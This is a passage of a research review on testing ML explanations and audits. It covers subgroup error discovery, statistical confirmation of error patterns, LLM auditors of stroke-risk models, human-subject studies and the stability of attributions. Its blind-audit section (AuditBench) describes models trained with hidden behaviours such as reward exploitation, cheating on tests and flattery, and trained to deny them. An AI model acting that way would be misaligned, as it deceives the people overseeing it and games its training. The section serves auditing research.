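| Spotlight | Dense regions with large errors | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| K-means | Similarity alone | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| CB-SLICE | Errors in predicted concepts | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Konforti and colleagues' own method, CB-SLICE, scored highest, but it had an advantage. It works only on networks that first predict concepts people can name, such as "blond hair", and then classify the image from those concepts. In these tests, the list of concepts included the backgrounds, hair colour and red ink that defined most of the faults. For those faults, CB-SLICE had to pick the relevant concepts from the list rather than discover them. Domino needs no such list and also works on ordinary networks, where it scored between 0.44 and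 0.75.

The scores also overstate how well every method works, because they use only ten images from the best-matching cluster. On Waterbirds, about seven of Domino's ten most typical images belonged to the right group, but only 17% of the whole cluster did, compared with 70% of CB-SLICE's cluster. A developer who didn't already know the fault also wouldn't know which cluster to look at, and people may misread what its images have in common.

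### Telling real patterns from chance

If someone tested all 9,920 groups in the 20-property example at the usual 5% significance level, about 500 would look significant even if the model's errors were random. Repantis and colleagues propose a procedure called JANUS for deciding which patterns to report.

JANUS starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties and splits the test cases into a discovery set and a holdout set. On the discovery set, it calculates the gap for each property, which is the error rate of cases with the property minus the error rate of cases without it. It then creates decoys by shuffling the yes and no labels of randomly chosen properties among the cases, and calculates their gaps too. Because the decoys have nothing to do with the errors, their gaps show how large a difference can arise by chance.

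Let L be the number of real properties and K the number of decoys. For a threshold τ, let R(τ) be the number of real properties with a gap of at least τ in either direction, and D(τ) the number of decoys that reach it. The estimated share of false findings is

(L / K) · D(τ) / max(1, R(τ))

JANUS picks the smallest threshold for which this share is at most 10%. Suppose 6 of 10 real properties and 10 of 200 decoys have gaps of at least 25 percentage points. Since 5% of the decoys reach this threshold, about 0.5 of the 10 real properties should do so by chance. The share is 0.5 divided by 6, or 8.3%, so the threshold is acceptable. JANUS then checks the six properties on the holdout set and confirms those whose gap has the same direction and is still at least 10 points.

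Repantis and colleagues first tried this on 160 questions with a difficulty built in. Each question asked a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to find a renewal code in a set of linked tables. In half the questions, one table linked the project directly to the code. In the other half, the model had to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code. The model got 52 of the 80 long lookups wrong (65%), but only 6 of the 80 short ones (7.5%). In one typical error, it returned the vendor's identifier, the result of the first step, instead of the code.

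JANUS confirmed six of the ten listed properties. Five involved long lookups, such as those with an indirectly worded question, so they probably describe the same weakness. The sixth was an unexpected pattern of fewer errors when the relevant rows came near the ends of the tables.

It confirmed nothing on two public benchmarks, where nobody knows the true error patterns. The model made 66 errors on 150 questions from MuSiQue and 59 errors on 115 from LongBench v2, but none of the 7 properties tested on MuSiQue or the 41 tested on LongBench passed even the discovery stage. SliceLine still found groups with error rates of 55–57% on MuSiQue and 85–93% on LongBench. A developer might well have spent time on those groups, but SliceLine's output doesn't show whether they would reappear in new data. In an extra analysis of LongBench, one property had a gap of 36 points in the discovery set and only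 5 in the holdout set, which shows how badly selection can exaggerate a pattern.

The lack of confirmed patterns does not mean that the errors were random, because the samples were too small to reveal moderate patterns. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes in which one property really did raise the error rate:

| Audit size | Confirmed when the true gap is 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | Gap needed for about 80% detection |
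|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 cases, 10 properties | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| 150 cases, 7 properties | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| 115 cases, 41 properties | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

Self-employed applicants in the loan example had an error rate 18 percentage points above everyone else's. That would be a serious problem for a lender, but audits of these sizes would usually miss it. An auditor who reports that no group stood out should also report how large a gap the audit could have detected.

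JANUS's decoys did no better here than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses. Both methods selected the same six properties in the table-lookup test and none on the benchmarks. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained, JANUS still confirmed at least one property in 8.5% of the simulated LongBench audits, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 lowered JANUS's rate to about 4%. JANUS's holdout check is more valuable than its decoys, and auditors can combine it with any search method.

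### A language model as the auditor of a prediction model

Attribution and subgroup searches each look for one type of pattern. A language model that can write and run code can choose its own tests, and Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, measured how well this works. They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, using data from a trial with 19,435 patients. From these they made 24 faulty copies, each with one of three kinds of flaw:

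- The model predicts too low a risk for one subgroup, such as older patients with a particular symptom.
- The model reverses a known risk factor.
- The risk jumps abruptly at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which were faulty. It could send invented patient records to a model and see the predictions, but not the model's internals. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on faulty models. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed risk factors. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, it listed the planted flaw first.

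Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the problems reported in the lists, and 60% of these failed a test they had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but small in the model, typically a jump that would move a patient's risk from 50% to about 54%. Another 15% of the checkable reports described something they could not find in the model at all.

False alarms were a particular problem for the clean models, where 21 of 24 runs reported at least one fault. The first fault listed passed the check in only six of those runs. An auditor who doesn't know whether a model is faulty therefore can't trust the first fault listed without checking it. A program can easily verify each claim, though, by sending the relevant patients' data to the model and measuring the effect.

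The prompt also asked for three kinds of problem that matched the planted flaws, though it didn't mention that any had been planted. A short script written for those kinds found all 24. Liu and Yang note that their test doesn't show what a language model would find if it weren't told what types of flaw to look for, which is when one would be most useful.

### Blind audits of language models

Faults in a language model can be harder to define than a wrong risk score. A model might flatter its users, or favour one country's interests in answers about foreign policy. In a blind audit, researchers train such a tendency into a model, and investigators try to discover it without knowing what it is. Their finding explains the model's general behaviour, and the audit tests which tools help them reach it.

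In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded answers. Three teams found the goal. Human investigators can take part in such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced them with a software agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and built 56 models for it to investigate.

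Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 hidden behaviours in four ways. They trained some models on example conversations that showed the behaviour and others on documents that described it, then used a milder or a stronger method to train the models not to admit it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only use ordinary chat. Three of the additional tools changed how it could prompt the model. Text completion has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, user sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and prefilling lets the agent write the first words of the model's answer.

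| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model that writes varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of automated test conversations (Petri) | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

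User sampling, in which the model writes a user's message, was especially good at exposing a model that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The model had learned what its training conversations looked like, so it produced users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model. None of the tools that read the model's internal activity helped identify this behaviour.

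Those internal tools are the closest counterpart to feature attribution for language models. Sparse autoencoders break down a model's activity into features that people can often name. Activation oracles are models trained to describe such activity in words. Both helped in some cases. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, ordinary chat succeeded in 1 of 16 runs, sparse autoencoders in 8 and activation oracles in 14. But prefilling and text completion with a helper model each succeeded in 15. Over the whole benchmark, sparse autoencoders helped little. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise reports that activation oracles have not clearly helped investigating agents.

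Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal relevant evidence and still not help the agent. The agent never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Pushing a model towards honesty made it report faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the same tools.

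The scoring was lenient because it did not penalize an agent for making nine wrong guesses out of ten. An auditor's report that listed ten hidden tendencies in a company's model would not be useful if only one were real. AuditBench's success rates do not account for false reports, which Liu and Yang count.

Auditors can also change the model instead of questioning it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) shows that a small amount of extra training on a fixed set of examples can bring out a hidden behaviour, even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. This could save auditors a long search for the right prompt. The evidence so far comes from controlled settings and doesn't include a comparison with other auditing methods.

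### How far planted faults resemble natural ones

A method that finds planted faults may still miss natural ones. AuditBench results depend strongly on how the fault was planted. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had been trained less strongly not to confess it, but in 22.2% on models that had learned the same 14 behaviours from conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess. On this hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve additional tools than with chat alone. Nobody knows which kind of planted fault most resembles a natural one, so a single success rate is a poor guide to performance on a new model.

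Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that narrow extra training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a tendency learned in ordinary training might be spread more widely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests tools on language models in a similar way, says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. The same concern applies to faults planted in simpler models. The flaws Liu and Yang planted were large, and GPT-6 Astra missed only the smallest reversal.

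The design can also undervalue a method by counting a natural fault as a false alarm. The models in AuditBench kept any odd behaviors they had before the extra training, and an agent that reported one of those got no credit. In Konforti and colleagues' digit experiment, CB-SLICE found an error group that nobody had planted, in which the network misread a 3 on the right as a 2. The recovery score could not include this group, so they could only describe it.

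Findings from models without planted faults can be checked against new data. Liu and Yang did this with the unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra reported in the eight clean stroke models, such as two symptoms that together raised the risk more than expected. They tested 601 of these relationships on patients who had joined the trial later. Only 11% held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. Among the relationships that had first passed a check on the training data, 33% held up, about the same as the 30% for an ordinary statistical search. GPT-6 Astra had described the models accurately, but much of what the models had learned beyond the well-known risk factors was noise.

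## Experiments with people who use explanations

Tests with planted faults mostly check whether a method's output shows the fault. To be useful, the output also has to be read by a loan officer or developer who then acts differently because of it. Researchers study this by giving some people an explanation and others none, or a different one, and comparing their decisions with known correct answers.

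### Decisions with and without an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, cite a meta-analysis that they say covers 370 studies of people making decisions with AI help. About half of the studies provided explanations, which on average did not significantly improve the decisions. Such an average can hide gains in some tasks and losses in others.

Two experiments tested explanations on professionals doing their usual work. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), three experienced fraud analysts reviewed transactions with the fraud detection system they already used. The explanations came from LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for models made of decision trees) and TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for such models. The experiment recorded the analysts' average decision time, accuracy, the share of frauds they caught and the share of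 legitimate transactions they wrongly flagged.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) tested the same three methods, again with three professional analysts. It had separate conditions for the transaction data alone, the data with the model's fraud score, and the data and score with an explanation from each method. The condition with data and score but no explanation was needed to tell whether an improvement came from the explanation or just from the score. The researchers also predicted that an improvised explanation method would do worse than the established ones. Such a method serves as a placebo, showing how much people gain from having any explanation at all.

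In the 2022 experiment, the researchers concluded that seemingly small design choices can lead to misleading results. The mix of cases can matter a great deal. In the 2021 experiment, half the sampled transactions were fraudulent. Suppose that with an explanation, analysts catch 85% of frauds instead of 80%, but wrongly flag 13% of legitimate transactions instead of 10%. In a half-fraudulent sample, their accuracy rises from 85% to 86%. If only one transaction in 100 is fraudulent, the same change in behaviour lowers their accuracy from 89.9% to 87.0%. With only three analysts, the results also depend heavily on individual habits, however many transactions each person reviews.

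### Following wrong advice

A good explanation should help people reject bad advice as well as accept good advice. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately. In the experiment, 200 online participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. Of the 200, 102 also saw a SHAP explanation and 98 did not. The researchers had altered some of the input data so that the AI was right only half the time.

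On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times in the 12 tasks, and from wrong to right 0.6 times, so the AI made their decisions slightly worse. Judging from the reported correlations, people who saw explanations made about 0.3 more harmful switches each than those who did not. This difference, about 0.2 standard deviations, could easily be chance in a sample of this size. The difference in helpful switches was less than 0.1.

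Matschak and colleagues nevertheless think that explanations can cause over-reliance, based on a survey participants took afterwards. People who had seen explanations found the AI's reasoning somewhat clearer. Those who found it clearer also considered the AI more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both views were associated with more harmful switches. Among people with similar levels of trust and similar views on responsibility, those who found the reasoning clearer made fewer harmful switches, but this decrease was smaller than the increase associated with trust and views on responsibility.

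But only the explanation was assigned at random. Someone inclined to trust AI might both rate its reasoning as clear and follow its mistakes, even if neither caused the other. The study therefore describes a plausible way for explanations to do harm but provides only weak evidence that they did.

People may also follow or reject advice without reading much of the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. After making a first choice, participants saw a suggestion from an AI that was right in 11 of the 15 cases. One group got no explanation. The others saw the importance of each feature as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

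Across all groups, 65.5% of first choices and 72.3% of final choices were correct. Someone who simply copied the AI would have scored 73.3%.

The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation missed the instruction. This doesn't necessarily mean they were careless, since the case was the easiest one and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Participants generally spent only about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them, so people are least likely to read an explanation carefully when they and the AI are making the same mistake.

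Compared with the group that had no explanation, participants took 1.9 times as long with highlights, 3.2 times as long with charts and 4.0 times as long with text. Charts and text also increased the odds that participants would switch to the AI's answer, by factors of 4.9 and 6.5. Highlights had no clear effect on switching, although they contained the same information.

Some of this persuasion was useful. When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched in 48% of cases where it was right and 34% where it was wrong. But the text convinced people with no experience of AI almost regardless of whether the AI was right. Those who read it switched in 77% of cases where the AI was right and 73% where it was wrong. Spillner and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and the subgroups are small, so the last result needs a separate test.

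### Attribution, rules and counterfactuals compared

*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (Chae, Lee and colleagues, 2025) directly compares three kinds of explanation. The researchers gave 179 people, mostly students and online participants, four loan applications based on the records of a Dutch financial institution. The AI's prediction was right for two and wrong for two. Participants made a decision, saw an explanation from LIME, Anchors or a counterfactual method, and decided again. The researchers told half of them that the AI was 96% accurate and the other half that it was 63% accurate, although the model was the same. The table combines both groups.

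| Explanation | Correct before (of 4) | Correct after (of 4) | Change in agreement with the AI (of 4) | Change in confidence (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2.13 | 2.33 | −0.27 | +0.07 |
| Anchors | 2.33 | 2.38 | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| Counterfactual | 2.07 | 2.38 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

Only the gain with counterfactuals was statistically significant, at 0.31 correct decisions or 0.43 standard deviations. Chae and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals improve performance, but the counterfactual group started with the lowest score, and all three groups finished within 0.05 of each other. The counterfactual group gained only 0.11 more than the LIME group, a difference that, on the published figures, could easily be due to chance. No group decided twice without an explanation, so some of the improvement may also come from having a second look.

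Changes in participants' confidence did not match changes in their accuracy. No explanation style changed confidence significantly, though it fell slightly with counterfactuals. The rules from Anchors improved decisions least, but participants were most satisfied with them and found them easiest to understand, so a lender that chose the explanation its staff liked best would have picked Anchors.

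Over-reliance on the AI was a bigger problem than the choice of explanation style. Participants agreed with the AI in more than three of the four cases and got only slightly more than two decisions right, barely better than the two they would have got right by always agreeing. LIME was the only method that significantly reduced agreement. Before seeing any explanation, people who believed the AI was 96% accurate got 0.26 fewer decisions right than those who believed it was 63% accurate, a difference nearly as large as the gain from counterfactuals.

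How a counterfactual is written can make a larger difference, at least to what people understand. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) had 252 online participants play refused loan applicants. Some saw a single set of values that would lead to approval, such as an income of $854. Others saw a range for each feature, such as an income between $412 and $1,013, with a guarantee that any application inside all the ranges would be approved.

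Participants then answered 12 questions. They had to choose the change most likely to win approval, predict whether a new application would succeed, and identify the feature of an approved application that could most easily cause it to be refused again. People given ranges answered 9.24 questions correctly on average, and people given single values answered 5.46.

Many of the errors came from the natural assumption that an application close to the suggested one would get the same decision. At least 45 of the 125 people given single values judged new applications this way, but Günther and colleagues' proofs imply that closeness doesn't guarantee the same result. A range does come with a guarantee, which made some of the questions easier to answer. The advantage is still real for an applicant who can't hit an exact income.

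Confidence rose along with understanding in this experiment. People given ranges called an outcome "very likely" instead of "somewhat likely" in an average of 2.17 of four predictions, compared with 1.31 for people given single values, and more confident participants also tended to score higher. Speed depended on the format of the counterfactual. Participants took about six minutes with a chart and about eight with text, but understood both equally well. VanNostrand and colleagues tested what applicants understood and did not require anyone to change their finances and apply again.

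### Finding where a model fails

In subgroup failure analysis, software may collect images on which a model makes many errors, but a person usually has to describe what those images have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people get this right. They used an ordinary object detection model, without planting any faults, and examined its failures to detect airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli in photographs.

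The researchers prepared 60 groups of images. Domino and another search algorithm, PlaneSpot, found 20 each, and the remaining 20 were random samples of the model's errors. Fifteen computer science students with some training in machine learning each reviewed 12 groups, without knowing how the groups had been chosen. For each group, they saw 20 images and wrote a hypothesis about where the model fails, such as "broccoli on pizza". This produced 180 hypotheses, three for each group.

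To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues looked for up to 40 photographs of the same object that fitted the description. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's detection rate on these was at least 20 percentage points below its rate for the object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

| Source of the images | Hypotheses that were correct | Images that fitted the hypothesis (of 20) |
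|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino did significantly better than random errors. Of the 136 checked hypotheses, 70 (51%) were correct. If all 44 unchecked hypotheses were wrong, the share would fall to 39%.

The number of images a hypothesis fitted had almost no correlation with whether it was correct (0.06, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), although people naturally feel surer of a description that fits most of the images they see. Among hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all the hypotheses from the two algorithms.

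Algorithms that group similar images with errors can suggest a weakness the model doesn't have, because they look only for errors. Suppose a model misses 20% of all giraffes and also 20% of giraffes near trees. Among 100 photographs of giraffes near trees, it misses 20, and the algorithm may return exactly those 20. The description "giraffes near trees" then fits every image in the group, although the model detects these giraffes as well as any others. A developer who collected more photographs of giraffes near trees would be wasting money.

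Participants also read the same images differently. All three people gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups the algorithms found, and all three descriptions differed for 30%. A team could use these differences by testing every member's hypothesis on new data, but a single developer who relies on one description may be acting on a personal guess.

These results cast doubt on earlier, more optimistic studies. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, showed 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft the visual features linked to an image classifier's errors. The error rate for purses, for example, rose from 31% to 42% when a feature that seemed to represent the buckle was weak or absent. Each practitioner examined two sets of errors. All 14 could describe the features in at least one set, and ten could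 describe them in both. They suggested remedies, most often collecting more varied images, and were enthusiastic about the method. But Singla and colleagues did not check whether the descriptions were correct, and the students' results show that people can describe a group easily and still be wrong about the model.

### Noticing that a model is unfair

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people who understand an explanation of a biased model trust the model less, as they should. The 818 participants were recruited online, and most knew little about machine learning. The model recommended loans based on age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. On test data, it recommended a loan for 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Participants saw seven cases, including a man and a woman who differed only in sex and got different recommendations.

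In the first part of the study, 438 people each saw one of six displays, which included two SHAP charts, LIME and Anchors. Participants who answered more questions about the model correctly tended to trust it less, with a correlation of −0.28. They also tended to perceive more bias, which was associated with lower trust. Once the researchers accounted for perceived bias, understanding had no significant effect of its own on trust.

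Understanding was highest with LIME and lowest with Anchors, but the comparison favored LIME. Participants answered questions about which features mattered most and in which direction they pushed the prediction, which LIME shows directly and Anchors was not designed to show. The researchers also used the same feature ranking, taken from SHAP, in every display, so the scores measure how well people read each display and can't show which method is more faithful to the model.

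Three further experiments each changed one thing at a time. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| What changed | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The display gave the features' effects explicitly | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| A fair model replaced the biased one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| A display designed to make bias less noticeable; same biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

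The second row shows that people could tell the two models apart, but only slightly. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the biased model would perceive more bias than a random person who saw the fair one only about 59% of the time. That is a weak response to a model that recommended loans to men 17 times as often as to women. An auditor who compared approval rates would have seen the difference immediately. Some participants called even the fair model discriminatory because sex and age were listed as features.

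The third row should worry anyone who relies on a lender's own explanations, because the lender could raise trust in a biased model by changing only the display. The effect is small, but the lender usually chooses the design, so Bordt and colleagues' warning about opposed interests applies here too.

Self-interest had a much larger effect on trust than any display. Kaufman and colleagues found that participants trusted the model 1.26 standard deviations more when they thought it would give them a loan, or when they agreed that it shouldn't give them one. People who expect to benefit from a model may therefore be poor judges of whether it is fair, whatever explanation they see.

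### How much an explanation could have helped

An explanation can fail to improve decisions because it contains nothing useful, because people use it badly, or because the task leaves little to improve. Guo and colleagues propose a way to distinguish these causes. The first step is to calculate the most that an explanation could improve decisions, before anyone tests it on people.

The calculation needs a list of possible actions, a list of possible true states, and a score u(a, s) for taking action a when the true state is s. It also needs past cases, to show how often each state occurs with each set of features x. Two benchmarks follow:

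R₀ = maxₐ E[ u(a, s) ]

R_X = Eₓ[ maxₐ E[ u(a, s) | x ] ]

R₀ is the best average score possible for someone who takes the same action in every case. R_X is the best average score possible for someone who sees the features of each case. The difference, R_X − R₀, is the most that anyone could gain from using the features, with or without an explanation.

Suppose half of a lender's applicants have strong files and half have weak ones, and that 90% of the strong applicants and 30% of the weak ones would repay. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Approving everyone is right 60% of the time, so R₀ is 0.60. Approving only the strong applicants is right for 90% of them and for 70% of the weak ones, so R_X is 0.80 and the maximum gain is 0.20.

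Loan officers will already achieve part of this gain without an explanation. If they approve 80% of the strong files and 40% of the weak ones, they are right 64% of the time, which leaves 0.16 for an explanation to add. (Strictly, the method uses the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees only the officers' decisions, but that is also 0.64 here.) If officers with an explanation are right 68% of the time in a randomised experiment, the explanation has added 0.04, a quarter of what was possible. If the officers had started at 79%, even a perfect explanation could have added only 0.01, so an experiment that found no effect would reveal little about the explanation's quality.

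Neither benchmark includes the explanation. LIME, SHAP and similar methods calculate their results from the features and the model, so an ideal decision-maker who has the features learns nothing new from them. An explanation can help only people who would otherwise miss or misjudge something. The ideal decision-maker is a demanding standard because they know exactly how often each kind of applicant repays. The standard can also be too low if people know something that the recorded features leave out, such as what a doctor notices in the examination room.

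Researchers can also give the ideal decision-maker the explanation instead of the features, to measure how much useful information the explanation contains on its own. Guo and colleagues did this for a decision about whether to perform a biopsy, using hospital records and chest X-rays. Using the features well could raise the score by about 0.12, or a quarter, over treating every patient alike. Examples of similar past patients, whether the model had given them the same prediction or a different one, contained more useful information than LIME or SHAP explanations. All four kinds of explanation contained much less than the features. An explanation that contains little of this information may still help by directing a doctor's attention to the right part of the X-ray.

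Guo and colleagues then reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Without help, they achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain, which left plenty of room for an explanation to help. Highlighting words with LIME raised accuracy by 0.10, and showing similar reviews raised it by 0.08.

But highlighting random words raised it by 0.07 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.10), so most of the benefit of the LIME highlights may not have depended on which words they marked. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully or follow the AI more often. If the experiment had compared LIME only with no explanation, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from LIME.

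In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. None of the explanations changed accuracy by more than 0.02, and some lowered it. According to the calculation, this was because almost none of the explanations contained useful information that was missing from people's own decisions. The researchers could have discovered this by first testing a few people without explanations, and then chosen a different explanation or task.

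Participants who predicted student outcomes in Spillner and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, had room to improve more than they did. Simple models could predict the outcomes with more than 95% accuracy, and the researchers had to weaken their AI to bring it down to 73%. The students' records therefore contained far more information than participants used. The small improvement was due partly to the explanations, which described a deliberately weakened AI, and partly to the participants, who often barely read them, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

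The same calculation also applies to audits. Guo and colleagues trained one text model on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them. An auditor, the language model Qwen3-14B, then had to tell which data a model had been trained on, using a piece of text and one to five features from a sparse autoencoder.

Three features contained nearly all the information an ideal auditor would need, yet they raised Qwen's accuracy by only 0.02, and five features raised it by 0.04. The explanation was good enough, but the auditor made little use of it, much as the agent in AuditBench often overlooked evidence its tools had found. No people took part, so the simulation doesn't show whether human auditors would do better. It does suggest that training auditors to read such features might help more than showing them more of them.

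## Whether explanations last when models and data change

A refused applicant may need months to act on a lender's advice, and an auditor may examine a decision a year after the lender made it. By then the lender has probably retrained its model, and different people may be applying. The experiments on how people use explanations presented each explanation once and never changed the model, so they can't show how long an explanation stays true.

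### Four kinds of stability

A method can be stable in one of these situations and unstable in another:

| What changes | What stays the same | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The run: the same calculation with a new random seed | Case, model and data | Overlap of the top features |
| The input: a slightly different case | Model and data | Change in attribution divided by change in input |
| The model: the lender retrains it | The advice already given | Share of issued counterfactuals that still work |
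| The population: different people apply | The model | Rank agreement of attributions between periods |

Overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. Two top-five lists with four features in common have an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67. With three in common, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43.

For two slightly different cases, x and x′, the measure of stability is |φ(x) − φ(x′)| / |x − x′|, where φ is the attribution. If two applicants differ by 0.02 and their attributions differ by 0.1, the ratio is 5. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) describes a variant that divides by the change in the model's output instead, because a faithful explanation has to differ when the model's scores do.

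The usual measure of rank agreement is Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of features and d is the change in a feature's rank. If the top two of five features swap places, ρ is 0.9. If the top two of 47 swap, it is 0.9999. A nearly perfect correlation can therefore hide a change in the main reason for a decision.

### Repeatable but not faithful

Conti and colleagues ran several explanation methods 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets, and counted how many of the top features kept clearly separate importance scores across the runs. For a random forest trained on heart disease data, SHAP did at least as well as LIME on 74% of cases, and LIME did at least as well as SHAP on 36%. On two other datasets, SHAP did better in every case because its results hardly varied between runs. A reader can therefore reproduce SHAP's ranking, though it may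 still be wrong.

LIME can pick the same top features on every run, yet those features can still depend on how it generates altered cases. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) tested it on models that detect network attacks in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*. They point out that LIME's altered cases can include impossible traffic, such as a connection whose maximum value is below its average. In six of 12 combinations of model and dataset, standard LIME picked the same top features on every run. When the researchers changed the sampling and made the altered cases obey the network's rules, the average overlap in those six fell to 0.575.

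The measure of faithfulness, a correlation between attributions and the effect of removing features, changed sign in five of the 12 comparisons. For neural networks, LIME's average correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.07. This drop doesn't prove that the rule-abiding version is worse, because the test replaces features with their averages, which can also create impossible traffic. Integrated Gradients was perfectly repeatable in both versions, but its average correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.43. An auditor who gets the same attribution twice therefore knows that the calculation is repeatable, but still has to test whether the attribution is faithful.

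### Attributions after retraining

Retraining can change a model's explanations even when it performs as well as before. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 boosted-tree models on records of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan, changing only the random seed. Accuracy stayed close to 79.5%. The most important feature kept its place in the SHAP ranking, but the order of features in the middle varied between models.

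*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that some of this instability in feature rankings is unavoidable when features are correlated. Suppose one training run produces a model that relies mainly on salary, and another produces an equally accurate model that relies mainly on bonuses. A faithful ranking must put salary first for one model and bonuses first for the other, so a ranking that stays the same for both has to treat the two features as tied.

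To see how common the problem is, they trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features changed order in more than 10% of the models. This doesn't mean that the main reasons are unreliable in two thirds of datasets, because a single pair is enough for a dataset to count. Datasets with many features are therefore more likely to be included, and 93% of those with 20 or more features were, compared with 35% of those with fewer. On Lending Club loans, no pair was unstable, because the correlated features differed clearly in importance.

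Caraker and colleagues also simulated a lender with 10,000 applications and 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on the model. This was likely because five of the simulation's eight features were correlated kinds of income. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, which makes little difference to someone who needs to earn more.

One remedy is to average SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models. On German credit data, this reduced the swaps between one pair of features from 40% to zero. *RoSHAP* (2026) also uses resampling, and favours features that are strong and stable. But if a lender makes decisions with only one of those models, the average may misdescribe it. The lender could avoid this by averaging the models' decisions as well.

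How well explanations survive retraining also depends on the type of model. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, retrained models 20 times on different random splits of 5,964 shipment records. The average overlap of the top five SHAP features was 0.80 for boosted trees, 0.76 for random forests and 0.38 for a small neural network. Removing the top five features changed predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points on average, against 4.7 for five random features, so the attributions still identified features that the models used. Much of the disagreement therefore came from real differences between the models.

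Some of those differences are avoidable. In *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, Côté and Côté (2026) compared car insurance models before and after updating them with new data. Each model adds up one curve per feature, plus terms for pairs of features. They measured the average squared distance between the old and new curves, which compares the models' structure directly, without SHAP. Keeping the training settings fixed between updates was one strategy that made the models more stable, with almost no loss of performance.

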